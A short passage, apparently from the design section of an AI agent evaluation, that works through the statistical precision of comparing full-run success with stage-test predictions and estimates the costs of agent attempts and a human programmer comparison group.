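If 20% of the full runs succeed and the stage tests predict 35%, the residual is 0.56 plus or minus 0.40. That is precise enough to show that the agent does worse than predicted, but not by how much.

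The agent makes about 3,150 attempts at stages in total. At $10 each, roughly the average cost of a session in the compiler project, the attempts cost about $32,000. If each of the 20 programmers works for 40 hours at $150 an hour, the human group costs another $120,000. The results apply to only one project, so a general claim about an agent would require repeating the design on several others. An evaluator with a tenth of the agent budget would do better to run the agent once on each of about 30 different projects and measure only how often it finishes.
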